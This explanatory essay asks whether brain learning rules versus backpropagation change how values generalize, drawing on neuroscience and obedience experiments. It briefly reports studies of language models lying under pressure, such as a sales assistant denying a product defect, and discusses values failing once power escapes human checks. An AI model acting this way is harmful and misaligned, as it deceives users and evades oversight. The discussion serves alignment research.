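# Whether differences between brain learning and backpropagation matter for how values generalize

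## The question and the terms it needs

Human brains and artificial neural networks both learn by changing the strength of connections between simple units. Nearly all large AI systems do this using backpropagation, a method that calculates how much each connection contributed to an error. Neuroscientists do not know what rule the brain follows, though few think it runs backpropagation in the form engineers use. AI alignment is the field that studies how to make AI systems act on the aims their makers intend. Some alignment researchers conclude that because AI systems learn differently from brains, their values will also carry over to new situations differently, so human experience is a poor guide to what an AI would do. Sceptics reply that how values generalize depends on the data and the goal of training, whichever procedure adjusts the connections.

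Honesty is a simple example. An eight-year-old girl has learned not to lie because her parents praise her when she owns up and scold her when she hides a broken cup. A language model has learned not to lie from examples of truthful answers and low ratings for false ones. Both then face situations they weren't trained for. The girl is about to photograph a woman with an ugly smudge on her face, and the woman asks whether she looks all right. The model is working as a sales assistant for a company that has told it to protect revenue, and a customer asks about a defect in the product.

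Psychologists have staged the photograph scene with children. *Deception as a Derived Function of Language* reports that most of them told the experimenter that all was well and later told someone else otherwise. This alone doesn't show that they had become less honest. *Face Culture and Prosocial Value Conflict* compared children aged 4–5 with children aged 9–11 and found that the older ones told more white lies but were also more willing to tell the truth when it served the other person's long-term goals. Children also learn from mixed examples. Setoh, Low and colleagues (2023) report in *Parenting by Lying* that parents who preach honesty commonly lie to their children. For language models, *Spilling the Beans* (2025) found that training a model to admit its mistakes in simple settings made it more honest in settings far from the training examples. How the choice of data affects this kind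 of generalization remains mostly an open question.

### Values, and how they differ from skills

A value here is a lasting influence on choice that favours some outcomes or ways of acting over others. The definition deliberately does not require the holder to feel anything or be able to state the value, so that it applies to both the girl and the model. Value generalization is how a value acquired in some situations guides choice in situations unlike them. A value is robust if it keeps guiding choice in the same direction when circumstances, power or incentives change.

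Suppose the sales assistant tells the customer that the product has no defect. A skill has failed if the assistant's world model, the learned part of a mind that represents and predicts how things are and will be, is wrong about the product. If the assistant gives the right answer when a user asks plainly and the wrong one only under the company's orders, then a value has failed. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) uses this contrast to measure dishonesty. It treats the model's answer to the plain question as its belief, and counts a different answer to the same question in a high-pressure context as dishonesty. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a remedy that relies on the same contrast. The remedy trains the model to answer the pressured request as it answers the plain one, using the model's own answers as targets, so the training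 adds no new facts. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which a short instruction to be honest raised honesty under pressure by 9 to 12 points, which would make little sense if the models had lacked the knowledge.

The girl with the camera fits neither description. She knows about the smudge and may value honesty as much as before, but kindness outweighed it. A single choice cannot show whether a value was outweighed or absent, so claims about how values generalize need observations across many situations.

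### Two ways to change a connection

A learning rule is the procedure that decides how each connection in a network changes after an experience. In an artificial network every connection has a weight, a number that fixes how strongly one unit drives the next. Training also needs an objective, the quantity that learning drives up or down. During pretraining, the first and longest stage for a language model, the objective is the error E in predicting the next piece of text. Backpropagation computes, for every weight w, how a small change in it would change E. This quantity is the gradient, and each weight then takes a small step against it:

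Δw = −η · ∂E/∂w

Here η is the step size. If increasing a weight would increase the error, the weight goes down. The calculation starts at the output and works backwards, layer by layer. Each unit's error is a weighted sum of the errors in the next layer towards the output. In post-training, the later stages that shape a model's conduct, developers change the objective, for example to a reward for answers that raters prefer, but they normally still use backpropagation.

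Local plasticity is change in a synapse that depends only on signals available at that synapse, including chemicals such as dopamine that the brain broadcasts widely. Theorists often write it as a rule with three factors. In the version that Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, set out, joint activity of the sending neuron j and the receiving neuron i first leaves a temporary mark e at the synapse between them:

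deᵢⱼ/dt = η · f(xⱼ) · g(yᵢ) − eᵢⱼ/τ

The activity before the synapse is x, the state of the neuron after it is y, and τ sets how fast the mark fades. The strength of the synapse changes only if a third signal M arrives while the mark lasts:

dwᵢⱼ/dt = eᵢⱼ · M(t)

M might be reward minus expected reward, or surprise, and a negative M weakens the synapse. The mark links the firing of neurons, which happens within milliseconds, to the consequences of an act, which take seconds. In this account, the girl owns up, the synapses that took part stay marked for a moment, and her mother's smile releases the chemical that makes the change permanent.

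M has no subscript because every synapse that the chemical reaches gets the same value. Gerstner and colleagues point out that backpropagation fits the same equation once M becomes Mᵢ, a separate error for each neuron. The two rules therefore differ more in where the third factor comes from than in form, because calculating Mᵢ requires a finely tuned feedback circuit from the output back to earlier layers.

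### Five differences that the debate runs together

People who say that brains and AI systems learn differently often have more than the learning rule in mind.

They may mean the error signals, where the words "local" and "global" are confusing. Dopamine is called global because it is broadcast widely. Backpropagation's error can also be called global, because it depends on the whole network's output, even though each weight receives a separate number. Mark Harnett, whose laboratory at MIT studies learning in mice, thinks a broadcast signal can work but is inefficient, because all the neurons and synapses effectively get one signal.

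They may mean the timing of learning. Developers train a language model in stages and then freeze its weights, so a conversation changes the model's input but not its weights. Brains show continual learning, which means they learn while in use, from a changing stream of experience. *The brain as a blueprint* (Etter, 2025) counts the split between training and use among the reasons why backpropagation is implausible as a model of the brain. The split is an engineering practice, though, and the update formula allows further updates at any time. The practical obstacle is that new learning in artificial networks tends to damage old knowledge. The brain may protect against this partly through replay, in which it reactivates past experience during sleep or rest and learns from it again. Engineers can imitate replay by mixing stored data into new training.

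Brains and language models also differ in where reward comes from. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain innate reward circuitry, in which genes largely specify the reward signals, so a child cares about sweetness and pain without being taught to. Much of the rest of the brain may learn from scratch, meaning that its outputs are useless to the animal at first and become useful only through learning within its lifetime. Some researchers therefore describe the brain as two subsystems, one that learns and one that steers the learning. A language model has no inborn steering subsystem; its developers choose the objective.

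Finally, children and models get their data differently. A child's actions affect what the child observes next, whereas a model in pretraining learns from text that people wrote, and its outputs don't change the text that follows. This difference is smaller in post-training, where reinforcement learning scores text the model produced.

An engineer could change any one of these without changing the others, so evidence about one difference is not evidence about the rest. For example, an engineer could keep backpropagation but add replay and daily updates, or train a robot by trial and error on a reward that imitates hunger.

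### The brain's own rule is unsettled

Neurons do not seem to meet some requirements of textbook backpropagation. The backward pass uses exactly the same weights as the forward pass, but synapses generally carry signals in only one direction. Neuroscientists call this the weight transport problem. In a 2020 review, *Backpropagation and the brain*, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues proposed that the cortex might approximate backpropagation. Feedback connections would change the activity of neurons lower down, and differences in that activity could represent the error at each synapse. In simulations, networks can also learn when fixed random weights carry the error back, so the backward weights don't have to match the forward weights exactly.

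O'Reilly (2026) goes much further in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*. He claims that only one current theory satisfies the computational, anatomical and chemical requirements together, a conclusion he calls deliberately provocative. In his account, the cortex predicts what comes next, and the outcome arrives about a tenth of a second later. The change in each neuron's activity between the two moments approximates the backpropagated error, so no separate neurons have to carry an error signal. The prediction and the outcome would alternate in the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus. Many ordinary inputs from higher cortical areas produce the prediction there, and a few very strong inputs from lower areas impose the outcome in bursts every 100 to 200 milliseconds.

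The most direct support comes from an experiment O'Reilly reports, by Jang and colleagues on neurons in vitro. They drove the cells on both sides of a synapse at one rate for 100 milliseconds and at a second rate for the next 100, and repeated this ten times. A rise from 25 to 50 spikes a second strengthened the synapse, a fall from 50 to 25 weakened it, and a constant rate, high or low, left it unchanged. This is hard to reconcile with older "Hebbian" theories, in which joint activity alone strengthens a connection, because the constant high rate involved the most activity but had no net effect. The experiment shows that synapses can respond to the direction of a change in activity, but not that such changes add up to a gradient across a working cortex.

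Evidence from human brain imaging is mixed. In *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether the gradients of eight artificial vision networks predict brain activity in people looking at photographs. They used functional MRI recordings from eight people and magnetoencephalography, which has much finer timing, from four. The gradients of all eight networks predicted the activity, and they explained some activity in higher visual areas that the networks' forward activations did not. But under backpropagation, the backward pass should follow the forward pass and work down from the top of the hierarchy. Instead, the gradients of every layer matched the recordings best at the same moment as the last layer's forward activations, and deep-layer gradients matched early visual areas. The correlation between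 a region's distance from the primary visual cortex and the depth of its best-matching layer was 0.35 for forward activations and −0.27 for gradients.

Raugel and colleagues conclude that brains and deep networks may share many of their representations but probably learn them differently. The correlations are modest, and neither recording method can resolve single synapses. The result is also less clear evidence against O'Reilly's proposal, in which the error exists only as a difference in activity between two moments, than against theories with a separate backward stream.

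Evidence from mice, however, suggests that the cortex has something like Mᵢ as well as M. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, linked eight to ten neurons in each of six mice to a pattern on a screen, which the animal had to rotate to earn a reward. Half of the neurons turned the pattern towards the target and half turned it away, so the experimenters knew whether each neuron's activity should rise or fall. Signals in the neurons' dendrites, their outer branches, differed in sign between the two groups as the error rose or fell, and suppressing these signals impaired learning. But the signals tracked how fast the error changed, whereas classical backpropagation uses the error itself. It is also unknown whether the signals guide changes in synapses or are only part of the neurons' ongoing computation.

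The brain may not have a single learning rule. In *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025) observed individual synapses in the mouse motor cortex and found two rules within one neuron. Synapses on the upper branches strengthened with the activity of their neighbours, while those on the lower branches strengthened with the firing of the cell itself. On this evidence, it is too crude to say that the brain only broadcasts a general signal while backpropagation tailors a correction to each connection.

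### The argument from learning to values

Written out in full, the case for expecting a difference has four premises:

1. Brains and gradient-trained networks learn differently.
2. With data and objective fixed, how a system learns changes what it learns.
3. The change reaches values as well as skills.
4. Human values are as robust, or as fragile, as they are because of how brains learn.

From these it would follow that an AI's values generalize differently from a person's.

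The first premise is safe if it covers all five differences, but open to dispute if it covers only the learning rule. The second premise is about what happens when the objective and the data stay the same, so it can't rest on innate reward, which changes the objective, or on learning by acting, which changes the data. That leaves the error signals as support, along with timing and replay if "the same data" may come in a different order. A clean test would train one network twice on the same data, once by backpropagation and once by a method such as evolution strategies, which try random changes to all the weights and keep those that score well. Any difference in the result would reflect inductive bias, a learner's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that also fit its training data.

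Oxford University's *Study shows that the way the brain learns is different* illustrates what such a bias might look like. A bear has learned to expect salmon where it sees a river, hears the water and smells fish. One day it arrives with a damaged ear. In a network trained by backpropagation, the correction for the missing sound also weakens the expectation of the smell, and the bear goes hungry. In a network that first settles its activity into a balanced state and only then changes its connections, the expectation of the smell survives the same experience. Rafal Bogacz, who led the research, acknowledges a big gap between such abstract models and the known anatomy of the brain.

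The bear's lesson is also about what to expect, not what the bear wants. Premise 3 has to cover the step from expectations to values. Shard theory gives one reason to accept that step, since it traces values to influences on choice that grew out of past rewards, which makes values learned structures too. A critic could accept this and still doubt that the effect is large, because any competent learner might end up with much the same honesty if the training data contain enough information about it.

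If the first three premises hold, an AI's values would differ from those a brain would have formed from the same data and objective. Premise 4 is a claim about people, and it connects that difference to how they actually behave. An adult may keep a promise under temptation because of the way synapses change, but reputation, friends, courts and the limited power of any one person could produce much of the same steadiness under a different learning rule. Premise 4 leaves open whether brain learning makes values generalize better or worse than backpropagation does, since the same feature of brain learning could keep people honest with their friends and let power corrupt them.

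## How well human values hold up under pressure, power and changed incentives

Premise 4 links the robustness of human values to the way brains learn, so it matters how robust those values are. Circumstances, power and incentives can change separately, and each change needs its own test. Researchers test changed circumstances by putting people in unfamiliar situations, power by giving them control over what happens to someone else, and incentives by changing what they gain or lose by acting on a value. Most of these experiments end within a day, so they cannot show whether a person's values last for years.

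The best-known experiments test people's reluctance to hurt an innocent person. Almost everyone says they hold this value, and an observer can easily see when someone acts against it.

### Orders from an experimenter

For *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), Milgram recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 from the New Haven area, including postal clerks, teachers, engineers and labourers, for what they believed was a study of memory at Yale University. Each met a mild-mannered accountant who was secretly working for Milgram. The two drew slips of paper to decide who would be the teacher, but both slips said "Teacher", and the accountant was always the learner. The experimenter strapped him into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist.

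The teacher then tested the learner on pairs of words and punished each wrong answer with an electric shock, one step stronger every time. The machine had 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts, labeled from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", with the last two marked XXX. The learner received no shocks, though each teacher was given a real 45-volt shock as a sample. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and soon afterwards he fell silent. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer. When a teacher wanted to stop, the experimenter used up to four prods in a fixed order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". If the fourth failed, the session ended.

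Twenty-six of the 40 men went to 450 volts, and none stopped before 300. Fourteen psychology students who had read a description of the experiment expected, on average, that 1.2% would go to the end. Many of the men sweated, trembled, stuttered or dug their fingernails into their flesh, and 14 had fits of nervous laughter. They would have had little reason for such distress if they had no objection to hurting people, so many of the obedient men, like the girl with the camera, seem to have acted against a value they still held.

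Between August 1961 and May 1962 Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled the 21 versions in which obedience meant going to 450 volts. Of the 740 participants, 323 did so, or 43.6%. The rate varied enormously from one version to another, as a selection shows:

| Version | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| The learner cries out from the next room (the baseline) | 25 of 40 |
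| The learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| The teacher holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| The learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Two fellow teachers urge the participant on | 29 of 40 |
| A fellow teacher presses the switches while the participant reads the words | 37 of 40 |
| The experimenter leaves the teacher to carry on alone | 9 of 40 |
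| Two experimenters give opposite orders | 4 of 20 |
| The teacher chooses the strength of the shocks | 1 of 40 |

Small differences between these rates mean little, because with 40 people chance alone can move a rate by about 15 points in either direction. Two versions that differed only in the actors produced rates of 65% and 50%. But the gap between 1 in 40 and 37 in 40 is far too wide to be due to chance.

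Because many versions differed in several ways at once, Haslam and colleagues coded each on 14 features and fitted a logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₁₄x₁₄

Here p is the probability that a participant goes to 450 volts, each x indicates whether a version of the experiment has a given feature, and each b estimates the effect of that feature with the others held constant. The absence of any order to raise the shock had the largest effect, with a coefficient of −2.79, which means the odds of going to the end fell to about a sixteenth. Refusal by fellow teachers cut the odds to about a twelfth, and letting someone else press the switch raised them about ninefold. The prestige of the setting made no reliable difference, although textbooks often say it did. Some of these estimates are fragile because several features occur in only one version. The estimate for refusal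 by fellow teachers, for example, depends on 40 people.

Fellow teachers also influenced participants more by refusing to continue than by urging them on. In the baseline, 25 of 40 participants went to the end. When the fellow teachers urged them on, 29 did, although the number could have risen to 40. When the fellow teachers refused, 4 did. If the participants had been indifferent to the learner, their companions should have moved them about as easily either way. The imbalance suggests that many already wanted to stop and that seeing others do so made it possible.

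### Later replications

Ethics boards no longer allow Milgram's full obedience procedure, so in *Replicating Milgram* (2009), Jerry Burger ended the session at 150 volts, when the learner first protests aloud. Of Milgram's participants who went past that point, 79% continued to the end, so willingness to pass it is a fair guide to what a person would have done later. Burger tested 70 adults in 2006 and found obedience only slightly lower than 45 years earlier.

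Unlike Milgram, Burger found that participants who first saw someone else refuse were about as obedient as those who had not. This may be because Milgram used two people who refused and Burger only one. Even so, it is less certain that seeing others refuse helps people resist than it seemed from Milgram's study, where only 4 of 40 participants obeyed to the end.

In Poland, Dariusz Doliński, Tomasz Grzyb and colleagues tested 40 men and 40 women aged 18 to 69 on a machine with ten switches. According to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, 90% pressed the last one. The tenth switch corresponds to 150 volts, not Milgram's maximum of 450, so the result doesn't show that Poles in 2015 were more obedient than Americans in 1961. All 40 men in Milgram's first experiment went past 150 volts, though their learner was still silent at that stage.

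More recently, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) tested whether a closer tie with the learner would make people less obedient. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, 40 participants taught the learner the material before testing him, while another 40 only tested him. Of those who had taught him, 77.5% pressed all ten switches, compared with 90% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But the experimenter had to prompt the first group more often, and that difference was statistically significant. Teaching the learner apparently made people more hesitant, though most still pressed all ten switches.

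### Whether the participants believed in the shocks

If the obedient participants in Milgram's experiments had guessed that nobody was in pain, they did not act against their values. Milgram's assistant Taketo Murata compared what participants said they had believed with the shocks they gave, but Milgram never published the comparison. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020) reanalysed it in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* and found that in 18 of 23 versions, those who fully believed in the pain gave weaker shocks on average. Dolan (2019) reports in *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims* that the analysis drew on 656 questionnaires. People who believed the learner was in pain were two and a half times more likely to defy the experimenter.

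Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris disagree in Scientific American's *Milgram’s Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*. They say that participants overwhelmingly reported believing the shocks were real, and that belief was very similar among those who obeyed and those who didn't. They also ask why people who knew the shocks were fake would have been so upset. They count 20 replications around the world. In one, participants followed orders to torment supposed job applicants with remarks until the applicants failed a test and lost their chance at the job.

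Both sides rely on what participants said afterwards, when anyone who had gone to 450 volts had a good reason to remember having doubts. Dolan mentions 91 conversations recorded just after the experiments, in which most of the obedient participants said they had continued because the learner was not really being harmed, though that could be either their true reason or an excuse.

Experiments with real shocks avoid this problem. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* reports that only 27 of about 800 volunteers disobeyed in one experimenter's earlier studies of coercive orders, including orders to send real shocks to another person. Such shocks are much milder than those Milgram's participants thought they were giving, so the figure is weak evidence about readiness to endanger a life. But it makes disbelief unlikely to explain all the obedience Milgram observed.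 Some of his participants probably did see through the deception, so the share who knowingly went against their values is lower than his obedience rates, by an amount nobody can now determine.

Lönnqvist (2026), in *Manufacturing Pessimism*, draws on archival research to argue that Milgram adjusted his procedure until it produced high obedience, then edited the teaching film to play down resistance. Lönnqvist is defending a wider thesis, that social psychology rewards gloomy findings, but the point about procedure holds without it. Because Milgram refined the situation to produce obedience, the 65% rate is a poor estimate of how people behave under authority in general. It does show that a common and sincere value often fails in at least one ordinary-looking situation.

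### What happens to the value

Psychologists still disagree about why participants in Milgram's obedience experiments kept giving shocks. Milgram thought they entered an "agentic state", in which a person carries out another's wishes and stops feeling fully responsible. According to a rival account, engaged followership, they identified with science and thought the experiment was worthwhile. On this view, they were still acting on a value when they obeyed, but that value was support for science rather than concern for the person they believed they were shocking.

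Supporters of engaged followership point out that the experimenter's first three prods, which were closer to requests, generally worked, while the fourth, a plain command, always led to refusal. They argue that if participants had become mere instruments of authority, as Milgram thought, the command should have worked best. Grzyb and Dolinski, who favour Milgram's account, answer that a polite request from someone in authority can work as an order, and that the fourth prod broke a promise that participants could leave when they liked. They also cite an experiment in which people obeyed just as much when told they were in a commercial marketing test, which counts against the idea that devotion to science kept them going.

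The participants' view of their responsibility doesn't fit either account neatly. When Milgram asked them to divide the blame, those who had disobeyed held themselves mainly responsible, while those who had obeyed blamed the experimenter only slightly more than themselves. They may have judged themselves more harshly afterwards than they did during the experiment.

Measurements taken during obedience give some support to Milgram. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* reports that people who send real shocks under orders have a weaker sense of agency, feel less responsible and less guilty, and respond with less empathy to the victim's pain than people who choose freely. So a value may fail to guide behavior because it is outweighed even at full strength, as the trembling suggests, or because the situation weakens it. Both can happen in the same person.

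### Power over other people

People who hold power have usually sought it, so comparing leaders with everyone else cannot show whether power changes people. Researchers can solve this problem by assigning power at random.

Milgram's obedience experiments had in one sense already tested how people use power, because the participants, acting as teachers, controlled the shocks given to a learner. When they could choose the strength of the shocks, one of 40 gave the maximum. In another version, the participant and two actors each proposed a level, and the learner received the lowest of the three. The actors always proposed an increase, but the participant could keep the shock low at any time, and only 7 of 40 let it rise to 450 volts. When the learner asked to continue and the experimenter said to stop, all 20 participants stopped. Few of these people used their power cruelly, though they also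 had nothing to gain by doing so.

The Stanford prison experiment of 1971 seemed to show the opposite. Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned 18 college students to be prisoners or guards in a mock prison in a university basement. He ended the experiment after six days because of the guards' brutality. Zimbardo said the researchers had not trained the guards, and he concluded that the roles themselves had made them cruel.

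Archival evidence has since undermined that conclusion. In-Mind's *Doing ill for 'the greater good'* describes the work of Thibault Le Texier, a French researcher whose book calls the Stanford experiment the story of a lie. It also describes a recorded meeting in which David Jaffe, the student acting as warden, tells a guard named John Mark that every guard has to be a "tough guard" and that the study will help to reform American prisons. Mark repeatedly resists. Lönnqvist adds that the researchers coached guards in detail on how to make the prisoners feel afraid and powerless, including by using blindfolds and strip searches. Much of what happened at Stanford was therefore obedience to the researchers, as in Milgram's laboratory, and the experiment cannot show what power does without the researchers' pressure.

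Two of the psychologists who wrote the In-Mind article had run their own prison study, in which they deliberately gave the guards no instructions. The guards were reluctant to impose discipline and lost control of the prisoners, and the system collapsed. The threat of tyranny appeared only later, when a leader who promised to restore order won a following among new guards. Zimbardo dismissed the study as "reality TV", and guards who expect an audience do have a reason to behave well. Still, the study did not reproduce the result that made the Stanford experiment famous.

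Another view is that power reveals what people were already like. If so, people with the same power should behave differently from one another, and they did. Some Stanford guards went to extremes, while Mark held out against direct pressure. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* (2025) compares how officer cadets and civilians respond to orders to give shocks. Five civilians gave many shocks that nobody had ordered, and no cadet did. This variation fits the view, but to establish it, researchers would have to measure people's values, then assign power at random and see whether the measurements predict who abuses it.

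None of these experiments closely resembles holding real office. They lasted days at most, offered no chance to get rich, and were observed by researchers, whereas an official may hold power for years with money to be made and few people watching. Random assignment also removes the effect of ambition, which in real life helps determine who gains power.

### When gains and costs change

Money does not explain Milgram's results. Milgram paid each man $4.50 and told him he could keep it whatever happened after he arrived. Grzyb and Dolinski told their participants at least three times, once in writing, that they could leave and keep their pay, and most still pressed every switch.

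Social discomfort may have been the stronger reason teachers kept going despite a man's screams. A teacher who wanted to stop had to tell the experimenter to his face that he would not go on, and Milgram himself thought that people dreaded seeming arrogant or rude. Grzyb and Dolinski cite a comparison of Milgram's versions in which an average of 54.61% of participants went to the end when stopping required an open clash with the experimenter, and only 11.25% did when it didn't. The comparison can't settle whether the clash made the difference, because versions without one usually also lacked a direct order, and Haslam and colleagues found that the lack of an order had the largest effect of all.

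In newer experiments, refusing an order means losing a small amount of money. In *When the brain says “No!”*, participants lay in a brain scanner and received 80 orders to give another person a real, mildly painful shock, mixed with 40 orders not to. They did this twice and earned €0.05 for each shock, so someone who obeyed every order to shock earned €8. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* has the same two kinds of run, and all 53 cadets in it refused at least once. In one run, 62% of the cadets refused at least a tenth of the orders to shock, and in the other 66% did, compared with 75% and 71% of civilians. Only six cadets refused more than 90% of the orders, and the other 47 gave at least some of the shocks.

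These results use a different measure from the 27 refusals in 800, which partly explains why they look so different. A person who gives 70 shocks and withholds ten has refused more than a tenth of the orders but has still hurt someone 70 times. Scanner experiments also offer a new choice on every trial, so a participant can refuse once without ending the session or arguing with anyone. Many people seem to have compromised by obeying some orders and refusing others.

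Competition for prizes also changes people's incentives. In the Robbers Cave study, researchers divided boys at a summer camp into two groups and had them compete for scarce rewards. In the published account, the competition made the groups hostile. Lönnqvist reports archival evidence that the researchers stirred up the hostility themselves, for instance by destroying property and blaming the other group. At an earlier camp, in 1953, the boys had resisted attempts to turn them against each other, and the researchers gave that failure little attention. Competition may still cause hostility, but these boys stayed friendly under more of it than the published account implied.

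The stakes in all these cases were small, such as five cents or a camp prize, so values that held up might still fail when people have much more to gain. We also can't tell from these cases whether giving in once makes a person more likely to do wrong in other ways.

### Far outside experience

Wei Dai and some other writers on AI alignment argue that human values may fail in circumstances far outside people's experience. People acquire their values in a limited range of situations, so their good conduct there is weak evidence of how they would act elsewhere. Milgram's obedience experiment was only slightly unusual, yet psychology students underestimated how many people would obey to the end by a factor of about fifty. A person whom nobody could stop, or who faced arguments designed by a far more capable mind, would be in a situation much further from human experience. If people are not reliably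 safe in such conditions, an AI that learned exactly as they do might not be either.

One reply is that people don't need values that hold up without outside support, because other people catch many failures early. In Milgram's experiments, for example, two companions who refused, or a second experimenter who said to stop, were enough to keep most people from continuing to the final shock. On this view, a fair comparison with humans would put an AI system under similar checks.

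The reply has two weaknesses. Institutions can also push people towards harm, as the experimenter's authority did in Milgram's laboratory and the warden's did at Stanford. Checks also work only while someone can apply them, and the worry about extreme circumstances is largely about power that has escaped them. Defenders of the reply can answer that institutions have to draw on dispositions their members already have. Seeing others refuse had such a large effect in Milgram's experiment partly because the participants were already uneasy, while companions who urged them on had far less existing inclination to appeal to.

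Milgram's results also partly support the earlier objection to premise 4, that a person's values may stay steady largely because of their surroundings. The obedience may have a simpler cause than the learning rule, since children spend years in schools where they get approval for doing what the adult in charge says.

A theory of learning therefore has to explain values that are sincere and widely shared but depend heavily on who else is present and what they are doing. It should predict that a person will hurt a stranger behind a wall when asked, tremble while doing it, seldom do the same to a friend, and hardly ever go as far when free to choose. It must also allow for differences between people, since in almost every version of Milgram's experiment some participants stopped while others, given the same orders, continued.

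## Does the cortex start blank, and what can genes then say about values?

Two people given the same orders in Milgram's laboratory could behave differently because they had learned different things or inherited different genes. How much genes can shape values depends on what the brain contains before it learns anything. The rule by which synapses change matters little for a dislike of cruelty if evolution can build that dislike in ready-made, but it could matter a good deal if a child first has to learn what cruelty is.

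### Byrnes's hypothesis

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, argues in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2022, last revised January 2026) that most of the brain learns from scratch. He includes the whole cortex (with the hippocampus and part of the amygdala), the striatum (defined broadly to include the nucleus accumbens), and the cerebellum. He estimates that these regions make up more than 90% of the brain's volume, with the cortex and striatum accounting for about 80% and the cerebellum about 10%. In his first version, he put the total at 96%, but he later removed the thalamus and a smaller structure called the pallidum from the list.

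If he is right, signals from these regions at first help the animal no more often than random signals would, so any useful behaviour that a newborn hasn't learned must come from elsewhere, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another that makes them run.

"Blank" is misleading, because the hypothesis allows genes to fix the learning rules, the large-scale wiring, the speed of learning in each area and the ages at which that speed changes. Byrnes would accept even 50,000 different learning rules in 50,000 patches of cortex, but he rules out a patch that usefully guides an animal before any learning. Similarly, engineers give image-recognition networks a layout that favours patterns among neighbouring pixels, but a network with random weights still can't recognise anything.

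Learning from scratch also differs from learning from the environment. Suppose a bird's brainstem can recognize a good song but doesn't encode how to sing one. Every bird of the species could still learn much the same song by trial and error, and observers would rightly call it innate. Not every lasting change in the brain is learning from scratch, either. A circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes the animal more aggressive as it wins more fights, but Byrnes regards this as little more than a counter.

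Byrnes isn't sure how many neuroscientists agree with him. O'Reilly endorses a cortex that learns from scratch, and a neuroscientist writing in Asterisk (*the sweet lesson of neuroscience*) calls Byrnes's synthesis remarkable. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides, who think the mind contains many evolved specialised mechanisms, would probably reject his view.

### Rewired ferrets and uniform tissue

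Surgeons can redirect a newborn ferret's vision into the part of its cortex that normally handles sound. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes the surgery, which damages a midbrain area that receives signals from the eyes and cuts the fibres that carry auditory signals to the thalamus. Axons from the eyes then grow into the thalamus's auditory relay, which connects to the auditory cortex.

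Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, discuss a follow-up in which researchers trained ferrets with rewired auditory cortex to respond differently to lights and sounds. The ferrets could still identify lights after the researchers destroyed the normal visual relay, but lost this ability when the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex. Cortex that normally serves hearing can therefore support a kind of seeing. But the ferrets only had to detect a light, and Makin and Krakauer argue that the auditory cortex may simply have run a general computation on a new input. The experiment shows that cortex is flexible, but not that it could do nothing useful before it learned.

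The similarity of tissue across the cortex is a second reason to suspect that cortical areas share a learning method. *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry* describes how the cortex begins as a layered sheet with common features throughout. Genetically controlled chemical gradients then mark out regions, and neural activity helps shape the finer modules within them. Byrnes argues that if areas with such similar circuitry handle vision, language and planning, the difference must come largely from what each has learned. He adds that three-layer cortex shades gradually into six-layer cortex, which would be odd if the two ran unrelated algorithms. Still, areas differ in thickness, cell shape and development, and tissue that looks the same under a microscope could differ in synapse strength, which is where any inborn knowledge might lie.

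The case for a blank start is stronger for the cerebellum. It has about 50 billion granule cells, more than half the brain's neurons, while the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information. Genes could hardly specify which of these cells connects to which nearby input, so Byrnes thinks the fine wiring is random. Genetically identical fruit flies do differ in the wiring of a similar structure. If the inputs arrive in random mixtures, the cells that receive them can't do anything useful until they learn what each mixture means. A critic who debated the hypothesis with Byrnes was willing to grant this for the cerebellum but not for the cortex, where connections between layers follow a pattern.

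The behaviour of newborns is more direct evidence about the cortex, because the hypothesis is about useful outputs. Byrnes cites a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph, who claim that the cortex doesn't control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. If they are right, the brainstem produces much of what looks like early cortical skill.

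### Maps and categories that form without sight

The same critic pointed out that some structure in the visual cortex appears before an animal has seen anything. When experimenters keep an animal's eyelids shut from the start, its neurons still come to prefer edges at particular angles, and the inputs from the retina still form an orderly map. Animals have seen edges for as long as they have had eyes, so evolution would have favored brains prepared to detect them.

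Byrnes can answer that learning starts in the womb, where spontaneous waves of activity in the retina may serve as practice images. That may be true, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, because he could attribute almost any newborn ability to learning before birth. The critic also asked when a brain counts as "initialized", given that wiring and refinement happen together. Whether edge detectors are innate matters less for values than for vision, since an animal born with them might still have to learn what a promise is.

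Regions that respond to people, faces and animals are more relevant to values. They develop in similar places in different people, even without sight. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* found that thinking about animals rather than places activated similar areas in sighted people and people blind from birth. In *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution*, adults blind from birth spent about 12 hours learning to recognise cartoon faces from sounds that encoded the faces' shape, layout and colour. Afterwards, part of the fusiform gyrus, a region that processes faces in sighted people, responded more to the face sounds than to scrambled sounds.

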